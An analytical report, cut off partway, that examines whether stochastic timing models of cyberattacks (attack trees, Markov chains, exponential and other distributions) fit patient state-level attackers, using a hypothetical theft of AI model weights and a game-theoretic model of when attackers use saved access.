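# Whether stochastic timing models fit patient, adaptive state-level attackers

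## How timing models of attacks work and what they assume

A stochastic timing model of a cyberattack treats the length of the attack as random. The analyst breaks the attack into steps, gives each step a probability distribution of durations, and computes the chance that the attacker reaches the goal by a given date. Security engineers use the result to compare defences and to estimate how long a system will resist attack. Their usual measure is the time to compromise, which runs from the start of the model's clock until the attacker reaches the goal.

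Much of the mathematics comes from reliability engineering, which studies how long a component will run before it fails. Unlike a failing pump, an intelligence service chooses when to act. It can break in and then wait two years, save a way in for some future crisis, or come back after the defender has thrown it out. Whether the same mathematics can describe such an opponent depends on a few assumptions that are mostly implicit in the formulas.

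### From one step to a whole attack

An attack step is one action that the model does not divide further, such as gaining a first foothold in a company's network. An attack tree places the attacker's goal at the root and the steps at the leaves, with gates between them that define how the steps combine. An AND gate requires every branch below it to succeed, while an OR gate requires only one. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave the diagram its name in 1999, and it suits real operations fairly well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, observes that a real campaign typically chains several attack techniques, some in sequence and some in parallel.

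Early attack trees let an analyst assign a probability to each leaf and compute the chance that the attack would succeed, but not when. Several groups later added time. *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* (Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues, 2014) gives perhaps the cleanest version, replacing the single probability at each leaf with a cumulative distribution function, F(t), which is the chance that the attacker has completed the step by time t. F(t) starts at or near zero and rises over time.

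The commonest choice for F is the exponential distribution:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The exponential distribution has one parameter, the rate λ, which equals one divided by the mean duration. A step that takes 60 days on average has a rate of 1/60 per day. The attacker has a 39% chance of completing it by day 30, 63% by day 60 and 95% by day 180.

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a step succeeds given that it has not succeeded yet. An attacker who has spent 200 days failing at a step that takes 60 days on average therefore still has 60 days to go on average. Statisticians call such a distribution memoryless. Whether real attack steps behave this way is an empirical question, and the formula's convenience is not evidence that they do.

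Arnold and colleagues use three rules for independent durations to get from the leaves to the root. An AND gate takes the maximum of the times below it, because the attacker must wait for the slowest branch. An OR gate takes the minimum, because the fastest branch is enough. They also add a sequence gate, which takes the sum, for steps that must follow one another.

In this example, an attacker tries to steal an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities. The attacker must gain a foothold in the developer's network (mean 60 days), then reach the server that stores the weights (90 days), then copy them out (30 days). Each step's duration is exponentially distributed, and the steps run in sequence, so the mean total is 180 days. These figures are invented and don't describe any real company. The table shows the chance of success by three dates, alongside the chances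 the same three durations would give under the other gates.

| How the steps combine | Total time | Mean | By day 90 | By day 180 | By day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | Sum | 180 days | 21% | 59% | 93% |
| AND, side by side | Maximum | 118 days | 47% | 82% | 98% |
| OR, any one is enough | Minimum | 16 days | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The time to complete the sequence has a mean of 180 days and a standard deviation of 112 days. The attacker has an even chance of finishing by day 156, more than three weeks before the mean. Under the model, a planner who relies on the mean and schedules a review for day 180 will be too late more often than not.

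A sequence is easy to confuse with an AND. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) cites an earlier claim that the steps under an AND always have a hidden order, and notes that most of the literature seems to contradict it. Arnold and colleagues appear to confuse the two in their own teaching example, a bank robbery in which the thieves break in, open the safe and escape. They compute a 57% chance of success within one time unit by treating the sequence as an AND, then report the same 57% for the sequence itself. The two probabilities cannot be equal, because a sequence takes the sum of its steps' durations and an AND takes only the longest. With their inputs, breaking in and escaping would fit into one time unit only 54% of the time even if opening the safe took no time. Adding all three durations gives about 28% for the whole robbery.

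### The same attack as a Markov chain

Software usually does this arithmetic on a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of states with random jumps between them. The weight theft has four states: outside the network, inside it, at the weight store, and finished. The chain jumps from each state to the next at a constant rate (1/60, 1/90 and 1/30 per day), so the time in each state is exponential and the future depends only on where the attacker is now. The finished state is absorbing, which means that no jump leads out of it. The time the chain takes to get there is the time to compromise, and for this example its cumulative distribution is

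F(t) = 1 − 4.5e^(−t/90) + 4e^(−t/60) − 0.5e^(−t/30)

with t in days. Putting in 90, 180 and 365 returns the percentages in the table's top row.

Arnold and colleagues get around the restriction to exponential step times by using acyclic phase-type distributions. A phase-type distribution describes how long a Markov chain takes to reach its end state, and with enough states it can approximate any distribution of positive durations. An analyst who thinks a step takes at least a few weeks can therefore split it into several hidden phases, each exponential, which makes near-instant success very unlikely. "Acyclic" means that the chain has no loops. Sums, maxima and minima of acyclic phase-type distributions are also acyclic phase-type distributions, so the whole tree can be represented as one chain.

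Even a short attack can produce a large chain. A twelve-step case study about a student who steals an exam paper produced 15,121 states, which their compression algorithm cut to 160. Their model of Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had 14 steps but only 94 states before compression. When they doubled the rate of one step at a time in this model, infection of the control computer had the largest effect, adding 17.6% to the chance of success by day 40.

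In this kind of model, the analyst can choose a curve of almost any shape, so an objection to the exponential curve alone does not rule the model out. But the analyst chooses the shape before the attack begins, and nothing that happens during the attack changes it.

Attack timing can also be modelled without Markov chains, using timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. In *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security*, Arcile and André (2022) survey very roughly a hundred works on timed automata and find that one of the two main lines of research is translating ever larger extensions of attack trees into these automata.

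### Where the rates come from

Software can fit a distribution to records of past attacks, if they exist. When there are none, Arnold and colleagues suggest asking experts for the mean duration t and using an exponential distribution with rate 1/t. They choose the exponential because it is the most random distribution with a given mean, so it adds the least to what the expert said.

Often the analyst has neither records nor a mean, only a probability: an attacker of this sort succeeds at this step with probability p within time t. Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, turn that into a rate. Set p equal to 1 − e^(−λt), solve for λ, and the result is

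λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

A 10% chance over 30 days gives a rate of 0.0035 per day, or a mean of about 285 days.

The formula is still used. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a tool that analyses accidents and attacks together, with a drone as the test case. The paper sets t to 30 days and p to a vulnerability's score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public estimate of the chance that a software flaw will be exploited in the wild. A program then uses the resulting rates to compute the mean time to failure. This is a large leap, because the score covers exploitation by anyone, anywhere, while the rate describes one attack on one machine. Pekaric and colleagues know that the numbers are rough, and they advise users to watch how the mean time changes as the system changes and to ignore its absolute value.

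A larger problem is that the attack's chance of success tends to 1 over time, however small p is for each step, as long as it is above zero. The 10% chance over 30 days becomes 72% over a year and more than 99% over five years. If p is above zero, so is λ, and e^(−λt) tends to 0 as t grows, so every step eventually finishes. The whole tree then finishes too, because a sum, maximum or minimum of finitely many finite times is finite.

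Kumar and colleagues point out this consequence, and their case study of a malicious insider shows it. They gave each step a success probability of 5%, 10% or 25%, used a ten-hour time frame, and found that the attacker is certain to reach the goal given enough time. The formula guarantees that result whatever the data. But a 10% probability could also mean that one attacker in ten has the skill for the step and the other nine will never manage it, in which case the curve should level off at 10%. The formula excludes this possibility and treats doubt about whether the attack can work as a delay before it succeeds.

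Arnold and colleagues accept as a premise that "when given enough time, any system can be compromised." That may well be true against the strongest attackers. But if success is certain, the model can predict only when it will happen, and a patient attacker controls that timing.

### The attackers in question

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The ranking combines people, money, skill and existing access, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. OC1 is roughly one amateur with a few days and $1,000. OC4 and OC5 are the state-level attackers.

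An OC4 operation is comparable to about 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, who spend a year and up to $10 million on one target. They have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. According to the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the most capable states' few highest-priority operations. Such an operation is comparable to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with up to $1 billion and use infrastructure and access that the state has built over decades. RAND pairs each class with a security level meant to stop it, which matters for how AI developers plan.

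The "year" in the definition of OC4 measures effort, as do the headcount and the budget, so it would be a mistake to use it as a duration in a timing model. A team may do a year's work in one stretch or spread it over five years. The definitions don't specify which, or what the team does after a setback.

### Four assumptions

To turn step durations into a calendar date, a timing model needs a start time for the attack. Models usually assume that the attacker starts at time zero and never pauses. In the trees of Kumar and colleagues, the signal that activates the steps goes out at system start. In a sequence as Arnold and colleagues define it, a step "commences at the moment another step is successfully completed." The models therefore include only working time, which an attacker spends actively trying to complete a step. They leave out waiting time, when an attacker could act but chooses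 not to.

This is reasonable for some attacks. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a new operating system, where many hackers start looking for flaws on the day it goes on sale and race the developers who want to fix them. An OC5 operation that draws on decades of earlier access has no comparable start date.

The model also assumes that each duration is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The analyst sets this distribution in advance, and nothing the attacker or defender later does or learns changes it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) keeps this assumption in a quite sophisticated model of advanced persistent threats, the security industry's name for stealthy, long-running intruders such as state services. The attacker does reconnaissance and chooses a route through the network based partly on where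 the defender has put sensors, but it does not control its pace. The defender's idle periods have exponentially distributed lengths, and during each one the attacker advances by a random number of steps drawn from a fixed Poisson distribution.

The assumption that steps are independent affects the forecast more than it seems to. Suppose that one hidden factor, such as the quality of the developer's monitoring, lengthens or shortens all three steps of the weight theft together. Each step keeps its exponential distribution and its mean, and the total still averages 180 days. But the chance of success by day 90 rises from 21% to 39%, while the chance by day 365 falls from 93% to 87%. When steps are independent, a slow one is often offset by a fast one, so the model predicts a narrower range of dates than is justified.

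The defender's actions don't change how long the attacker's steps take. Arnold and colleagues model a countermeasure by deleting the steps it prevents and running the analysis again. In the exam case, a ban on sending exams by email cuts the risk of theft within the school's twelve opening hours by about a third, and does better than buying safe deposit boxes. The student in the model loses the mailbox route but carries on with the others at the same rates as before. Kumar and colleagues improve on this by letting the defender act during the attack. Detection and mitigation each take an exponentially distributed time, and together they can block a step. But the rates are fixed for both defender and attacker, so neither model includes an attacker who slows down because the monitoring has improved, or who strikes while the security team is away.

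Finally, in models that include detection, it commonly ends the attack. *An Adversarial Model for Attack Vector Vulnerability Analysis* (2019), which concerns power and gas networks, uses a Markov chain whose absorbing state is the operator's discovery of the attacker. Kouam and Rass likewise send a detected attacker to an absorbing state.

This changes the long-run result, because the attacker must now finish before being detected. If the weight theft carries a constant risk of detection, with a mean time to detection of 365 days (also an invented figure), the attacker completes the foothold before detection with probability 86%, then reaches the store with probability 80%, and then copies the weights out with probability 92%. The chance of success therefore levels off at the product of these, 64%, instead of tending to 1. In the other 36% of cases, the defender finds the attacker, who never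 returns.

In other models, detection helps the defender less. In the game that Kouam and Rass extend, a defender who discovers a backdoor only pushes the attacker back to the point just before it. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) applies its method to an oil pipeline and assumes that the attacker retries a detected step 30 days later, so detection delays the campaign but does not end it.

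## Whether attack steps are memoryless

If the exponential distribution is right, a team six months into an attack step is no closer to success than on its first day. The reason is the constant hazard rate. In symbols, the hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

where F(t) is the chance that the attacker has finished by time t, and f(t) is the slope of F at that moment. For the exponential, f(t) is λe^(−λt) and 1 − F(t) is e^(−λt), so h(t) equals λ on every day.

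Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares a memoryless process to radioactive decay. An atom that has survived for a thousand years has the same half-life as a new one. Likewise, if gaining a foothold is memoryless and takes 60 days on average, an attacker who has not yet succeeded has a 50% chance of doing so within the next 42 days or so, however long they have already been trying.

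Current models still treat attack steps as memoryless, which is an odd description of skilled people at work. In the intrusion game of Kouam and Rass, the number of steps the attacker takes before the defender returns follows a geometric distribution, which is the memoryless distribution for whole numbers. If the attacker averages one step a week and the defender stays away for two weeks on average, the chance of one more step before the defender returns is always two in three, whether the attacker has taken no steps so far or twenty.

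### Why hazard rates rise and fall

Learning and preparation raise the hazard rate. A team that has spent months mapping a network, testing tools and ruling out dead ends should have a better chance of succeeding on a given day than it had at the start. The Weibull distribution can express this with one extra parameter, the shape k. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and stays constant if k equals 1.

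With a Weibull shape of 2, the hazard grows in proportion to the time already spent. If gaining a foothold takes 60 days on average, the attacker has a 2% chance of success by day 10 and a 96% chance by day 120. An exponential with the same mean gives 15% and 86%. A model that ignores preparation therefore predicts too many quick successes and too many very long attempts.

A hazard rate can also fall without any attacker slowing down. Suppose half the attackers who try a step are strong and need 10 days on average, while the other half are weak and need 350 days. Each attacker is memoryless, and the overall mean is 180 days. The table compares this mixture with a single exponential distribution that has the same mean.

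| | By day 30 | By day 180 | By day 365 | By day 730 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half strong, half weak | 52% | 70% | 82% | 94% |
| One exponential, mean 180 days | 15% | 63% | 87% | 98% |

The single exponential badly understates the early hazard and somewhat overstates the later one. In the mixture, the hazard starts at 5.1% per day, drops to 0.8% by day 30 and reaches 0.3% by day 60. It falls because the strong attackers succeed and leave the pool, so the weak ones make up a growing share of those still trying.

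If an attacker from this population has tried for 30 days and failed, the expected remaining time until success rises from 180 days to about 330, because the attacker is probably weak. But a defender who knows the attacker is strong should still expect the attacker to succeed in another 10 days. An AI developer worried about a leading intelligence service is in that position, so the average over all attackers is of little use to it.

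The effects of learning and mixing can also cancel out. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when members of a population share a Weibull shape but differ in strength, the right spread of strengths can give the pooled curve any Weibull shape up to the shared one. A Weibull curve with shape 1 is exponential, and therefore memoryless, so a pool of attackers can look memoryless even though every attacker in it gets better with time.

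Zhao studies how AI agents fail at long tasks, but the proof concerns the curves and applies equally to attack durations. A good exponential fit to many different attackers' times is therefore weak evidence that any one of them is memoryless.

### When the exponential is a good approximation

There is still a reasonable argument for using an exponential distribution. If an attacker makes many independent attempts, each with the same small chance of success, the total time to success will be close to exponential however the attempts are spaced.

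An attacker who makes one attempt exactly every 10 days, with a 1% chance of success each time, has a 26% chance of having succeeded by day 300, after 30 attempts. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 days also gives 26%. The regular schedule hardly matters, because almost all of the uncertainty is about which attempt will work.

Da, Xu and Xu (2016), in *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*, derive a version of this result in a model they first presented in 2014. As the defence becomes very strong, the chance of compromise by time t in a given environment approaches 1 − e^(−pt/μ), where p is the chance that one attack succeeds and μ is the mean time between attacks. An analyst then needs only the mean time between attacks, not the full distribution of those times.

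An exponential model of the time until an attack on a well-defended target succeeds assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work. If each failure teaches the attacker enough to raise the next attempt's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of success by day 300 rises from 26% to 53%. The model is sensible for criminals who scan the internet with the same tool every week, but a team that studies why its last attempt failed does not meet its assumptions.

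### Evidence from recorded attacks

The best-known evidence for exponential attack times comes from experiments with students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, in which final-year computer engineering students were allowed to attack 22 networked workstations that other people were using for ordinary work. The students already had legitimate accounts. The researchers planted no flaws, and the system administrator usually intervened only when something stopped working.

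The pilot study cautioned against borrowing elapsed time as a measure from reliability engineering, because elapsed time means little when nobody is attacking. It argued that a security measure should instead count the attacker's effort, including time, skill and money. An exponential distribution found by measuring effort would describe only the time attackers spend working.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) divides an attack into three phases, based on data from the later experiments, which included 59 breaches. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed. In the standard attack phase, they succeed much more often, and the times between breaches appear to be exponentially distributed. In the innovative attack phase, the chance of success drops again. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997),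 adds that breaches in the learning phase result more from luck than from deliberate action.

Later modellers can cite this as support for exponential steps only in the middle phase. Over the whole attack, the hazard starts low, rises and then falls. The sample is also too small to detect a mild learning effect reliably. Even if all 59 breaches had belonged to the middle phase, they would determine the Weibull shape only to within about ±0.2. Zhao's result applies too, because the data pool several attackers.

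The standard attack phase, where the exponential fits, may also be the least relevant to a hardened target. Standard attacks use methods that already exist, so a company that has closed off the known methods forces its attackers to invent new ones, which puts them in the innovative phase. This is an inference from the three-phase hypothesis, since the students attacked a system with fairly ordinary security.

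In the largest test, other distributions fitted intrusion times better than the exponential. Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2013) compared how closely the exponential and several other distributions fitted records of 203,025 malware intrusions on 261,757 computers in one enterprise. The log-normal, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fitted the times between intrusions better. The Pareto, which has a long tail of very large values, fitted the time to the first intrusion better.

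A Pareto distribution has a falling hazard, which a mixture of careful and careless computer users would produce. Holm also found that the times got shorter with each successive intrusion on a computer. Perhaps the first infection weakened the computer, or attackers learned something about it. But the computers that reach a fourth or fifth intrusion are disproportionately those that were always easy to infect, so some shortening could appear even if no computer changed.

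Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes a similar finding in a study of intrusion reports from several organisations' networks. For at least some of the organisations, the reports clearly did not follow a Poisson process, in which events arrive at a constant rate with exponentially distributed gaps.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found that several quantities close to attack times don't follow an exponential distribution. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) studied how long published software flaws take to enter the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. They fitted a Weibull distribution to 1,362 entries and found a shape parameter of 0.605, which means the hazard on day 90 is about a sixth of the hazard on day 1.

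They attribute the decline to attackers moving on to newer flaws and defenders installing patches. Both surely happen, but the curve would also fall if some flaws were easy to exploit and others hard, even if each flaw's hazard were constant. A shape parameter of 0.605 therefore does not establish that the hazard of any single flaw declines.

The fit excludes about one in six entries, and these may be more revealing about state attackers than the rest. They include 131 flaws with a recorded delay of zero, treated as zero-day exploits, and another 131 that attackers had exploited before publication. An attacker who can discover flaws independently does not have to wait for publication, so measuring the delay from publication is wrong for that attacker.

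The defender's side has the same problem. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Patching times had heavy tails, meaning a few flaws stayed open for an extremely long time, and mixtures of heavy-tailed distributions fitted the data better than an exponential distribution. A timing model that gives the defender a constant repair rate will tend to miss these long-lived flaws, which a patient attacker could exploit.

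None of these datasets includes repeated timings of the same attacker at the same step. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) comes closer, with 100 attacks by each of four language models on a single target. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, broke into at least one service in all 100 runs. It took an average of 6.04 iterations, with a standard deviation of 1.95. If every iteration had offered the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 5.5.

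Google's Gemini was even more regular. Its 92 successful runs took an average of 4.0 iterations, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A memoryless process with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 3.5. Gemini probably has to complete the same few preliminary steps every time, so its hazard is close to zero at first and then jumps. These attacks show that a routine procedure can be far from memoryless, but they took only 15 to 30 seconds on an easy target, so they are weak evidence about a year-long operation.

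Pooled data can also mislead in research on AI agents' failures. Ord originally found that a constant hazard of failure explained the results of METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Zhao recounts that later analysts fitted Weibull shapes below 1 to such data, and that Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Ord had already warned in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could make the hazard appear to fall.

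Zhao addresses this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once, but if the hazard rises, the single long run is harder. Under several assumptions that the data cannot confirm, this comparison rules out a constant or falling average hazard for the five frontier models in METR's first data release, the reverse of what the pooled curves had suggested. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Nobody can run the same comparison on an intelligence service, because a team making a second attempt would benefit from what it learned in the first.

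### What the records leave out

Neither the Chalmers data nor Holm's data include any identified state operations. The Chalmers attackers were students who had at most a few weeks' experience with the target. Some of the malware in Holm's enterprise may have come from governments, but the records do not distinguish those cases, and ordinary malware would dominate any fitted distribution.

A larger dataset of the same kind would not solve this, because a log of detected intrusions cannot contain the undetected ones. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of a security control that stops 70% of attempts and never detects the other 30%. Its log contains only the attempts it stopped, so an analyst who trusts the log will conclude that the control is almost perfect.

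The same selection distorts estimates of time. A company might log the intrusions it discovers over three years, with intruders breaking in at random times during that period. If dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, is exponential with a mean of 30 days, the log will contain 97% of the intrusions when it closes. If the mean is five years, it will contain only 25%. The most capable attackers put the most effort into staying hidden, so the intrusions that matter most here are the most likely to be missing. Even when investigators find one, they may not be able to tell when the attackers began working on it.

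The evidence both for and against the exponential distribution comes mainly from attackers other than states. It gives good reason to doubt the exponential as a default, but it does not establish which distribution fits state attackers, so it would be a mistake to use Holm's log-normal or Pareto curve to model an espionage campaign.

### Repairing the shape

Phase-type distributions, which build a duration from hidden exponential phases, would largely solve the problem if it were only the shape of the curve. A step has a rising hazard when the attacker must complete its phases in order.

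For example, a model can split the 60-day foothold into four phases that average 15 days each. The mean stays at 60 days, but the chance of success by day 10 falls from 15% to 0.5%. The expected remaining time also now falls as the team keeps trying. After 180 days it is 19 days, compared with 60 under the exponential, because the team has probably reached the last phase.

A phase-type distribution can just as easily have a falling hazard. The mixture of strong and weak attackers is one example, with two phases in parallel. The Markov chain starts in the 10-day phase or the 350-day phase with equal probability and finishes when it leaves that phase. Heavy tails are harder to model because every phase-type distribution eventually decays exponentially, but a distribution with enough phases can approximate a Pareto curve over any period a planner is likely to care about.

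Other models replace the exponential distribution. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* uses a semi-Markov chain, which lets the time spent in each state follow any distribution, and models the attacker's skill and the system's abilities with uniform distributions. Unlike an exponential distribution, a uniform distribution puts an upper limit on the time to complete a phase.

All of these repairs leave each step's time distribution fixed and, in attack trees, independent of the other steps. Adding phases describes past durations better, but the modeled attacker still can't respond to what happens.

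### Dependence between attacks

Some researchers have tried to relax the independence assumption by letting one attack affect the likelihood of another. A common tool is the Hawkes process, in which every attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) uses one to calculate how much a company should spend on security. It cites studies of internet threats and data breaches in which attacks arrive in clusters that a Poisson process cannot reproduce. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) uses a model from epidemiology, in which the rate of new incidents depends on the number of firms already infected.

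The amount of clustering depends on the timescale. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) fitted several models to alerts from an intrusion detection system. A Hawkes process did best on a small sample, and the effect of one alert on the next was strongest over one or two minutes. Over longer windows that effect faded, and a Poisson process whose rate drifted over time did about as well. Alerts that trigger each other within minutes probably reflect automated tools, and they are poor evidence about decisions a team makes over months.

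Da and colleagues go further by trying to model adaptive attacks. In their model, a computer faces attacks from infected neighbours and malicious websites, and it is compromised when an attack's magnitude exceeds the strength of its defences. The number of infected neighbours is random and affects both how strong the attacks are and how quickly they come. Attacks are independent once that number is known, but they look related to an observer who doesn't know it. A strong attack that fails is likely to precede another strong one, and a short gap between attacks is likely to precede another short gap.

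They interpret this pattern as an attacker increasing the pressure until an attack succeeds, but the mathematics supports a more modest reading. Suppose that a computer is equally likely to be in a harsh environment, with attacks every 10 days on average, or a mild one, with attacks every 350 days. If the first attack comes after 5 days, the environment is almost certainly harsh, and the expected wait for the next attack is 25 days. If the first attack comes after 60 days, the expected wait is 318 days. The forecast changes because the observer has learned about the environment, not because the attacker has reacted to anything.

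A real attacker might go quiet after a burst of failed attempts to let the defenders relax. One variant of the model lets attacks grow stronger and more frequent over time, but on a schedule that doesn't depend on whether earlier attacks worked. Da and colleagues acknowledge that "full-fledged *adaptive* and *coordinated* attacks" can violate their independence assumption.

A timing model can therefore be wrong about a duration in two ways. It may have the wrong shape, such as an exponential for a step that takes weeks of preparation, which better data and more phases can correct. It may also be wrong because the attacker chose how long to wait. A team that gains a foothold in March and moves on in October may have needed all seven months, or it may have needed two weeks and waited for a reason. An analyst with enough records of such delays could fit a curve to them, and it might match past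 delays very well, but it would stop matching as soon as the attackers had different reasons to wait.

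## Attackers who wait and hold access in reserve

Better defences make an attacker's work take longer, but they may lead an attacker who is waiting with access to strike sooner, because the access is less likely to last. A timing model with one fixed duration per step cannot reproduce both effects.

### Working time, waiting time and dwell time

Security companies can rarely see how much of an operation attackers spent working and how much they spent waiting, so they publish dwell time, the time from intrusion to discovery.

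The three measures can differ greatly, as the weight theft shows. Suppose each step takes its average time. The attacker spends 60 days gaining a foothold and 90 days reaching the weight store, waits 400 days for the developer to finish training a better model, then copies out the weights over 30 days. The developer discovers the intrusion 100 days later. The time to compromise is 580 days, of which 180 are working time and 400 are waiting time. The dwell time is 620 days, because it excludes the 60 days spent gaining a foothold and includes the 100 days between the theft and its discovery.

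If the developer had caught the intruder 50 days after the break-in, the dwell time would have been 50 days, however long the intruder was prepared to wait. A spy who copies a minister's email every night for two years has a long dwell time but no waiting time.

The best-known dwell-time statistics come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for intrusions investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before, and a median of 122 days for espionage. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to long-term espionage and to operations by North Korean IT workers, so the rise partly reflects which cases reached the investigators. The espionage median also doesn't separate the time spies spent stealing, exploring or waiting.

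A Bulgarian case from November 2026 shows how strongly dwell time depends on the defender. Hackers had spent five years in government networks and taken at least 130 GB of documents. *Bulgaria Disrupts Five-Year Cyberespionage Operation* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a new national monitoring system uncovered the operation. If Bulgaria had installed that system two years earlier, the dwell time might have been three years, and without the system the case might not appear in any statistics.

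Nothing in the Bulgarian case suggests that the attacker waited deliberately. The stolen data averages about 70 MB a day, which could mean steady theft or a few large thefts. Paganini (2026), in *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying*, notes that the attacker and the full impact remain unknown, so even state involvement is unproven.

### When waiting pays

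In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) propose a simple model of deliberate waiting. The attacker holds a "cyber resource", meaning a way to exploit a particular weakness in a particular target. The resource might be an insider or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Access already gained inside a network also fits this definition.

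Once per period, roughly a year, the attacker sees what is currently at stake and decides whether to use the resource or save it. The stakes might be high in a war, moderate when the target has a new technology worth stealing, and low in a quiet year. The attacker knows how often each level of stakes occurs, but not when the next high one will come. The decision depends on these quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next period if the attacker uses it now.
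- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if the attacker leaves it alone.
- The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next period is worth today.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will use the resource.

Let p be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given period, and G their average size when they do. With probability p, the attacker uses the resource, gains G, and still has the resource next period with probability S. Otherwise the attacker saves it and still has it with probability P. The value V of holding the resource is therefore

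V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + wp(P − S))

The attacker's best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a fair die, so the stakes in each period are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The table uses their die with a patient attacker (w = 0.98) whose resource usually stops working once used (S = 0.2). The average wait is the average number of periods up to and including the first in which the stakes reach the threshold.

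| Persistence P | Best threshold T | Average wait | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 periods | 4.42 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.5 periods | 4.93 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2 periods | 5.42 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 3 periods | 5.84 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 periods | 6.64 |

At a persistence of 0.95, the attacker should act only on a 5 or a 6. This policy is worth about a third more than using the resource at every opportunity, which has a value of 4.35, but it carries a 9% chance of losing the resource before ever using it. At a persistence of 0.5, the same policy would raise that chance to 50%, so the best threshold drops to 2.

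Suppose the defender causes that fall in persistence by patching faster. The attack is then likely to come sooner, since the chance that the attacker acts in the first period rises from 33% to 83%. The defender is still better off, assuming that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, because V falls from 5.84 to 4.42.

An analyst using a fixed distribution would miss this change. In the analyst's attack tree, patching might slow or remove some steps, but it could not make the attacker act sooner. A distribution fitted to delays from before the change would still give a 33% chance of action in the first period.

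While the attacker's threshold stays fixed, the chance of a high enough roll is the same in every period, so the wait is memoryless. A memoryless curve could fit years of data almost perfectly. The forecast would still fail as soon as the attacker changed the threshold, even though the distribution had the right shape.

The best threshold also depends on w, stealth and how the stakes are distributed. At a persistence of 0.95, lowering w from 0.98 to 0.9, the value Axelrod and Iliev use, reduces the threshold from 5 to 4. Raising stealth from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces it to 3, since an attacker who can probably use the resource again has less reason to save it. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should wait for the 32, which takes six periods on average. Axelrod and Iliev think international politics resembles this case, because the most important events matter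 far more than typical ones.

An attacker has no reason to wait when the stakes are constant. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers earns about the same in any month, and so should start using a resource as soon as possible and keep using it as long as possible. The value of an AI developer's weights changes with each new model, so a thief who can probably copy them only once has some reason to choose when to steal them.

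The model is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its date. It assumes that the stakes in one period do not affect those in the next, but a real crisis may build over months. Its parameters are also hard to measure. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that others independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. If rediscovery were the only danger, annual persistence would be about 0.98 or 0.99, but a defender can also close a flaw by replacing the software or changing the network.

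Their case studies are weak tests of the model because they mostly infer its parameters from what the attacker did. For example, to explain why China used its tools for everyday industrial espionage when the stakes were moderate, they suggest that it may have expected the tools to become useless soon, or may have expected to use them repeatedly without being noticed. Either explanation would fit the model, so the case could hardly have counted against it.

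Axelrod and Iliev also discuss a case in which a state seems to have acted sooner than was optimal under the model. In 2010, China cut off exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan over a detained ship's captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China would have done better to save this leverage for a bigger dispute. A defender using the model to predict the date would have expected China to wait.

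### Access gained before the clock starts

Pre-positioned access is access that an attacker gains and keeps to use later, at a time they choose. It shortens the attack that remains. The next table shows the chance of success from three starting points in the earlier three-step weight theft, with the same exponential durations. We assume that the attacker works without pausing once the clock starts.

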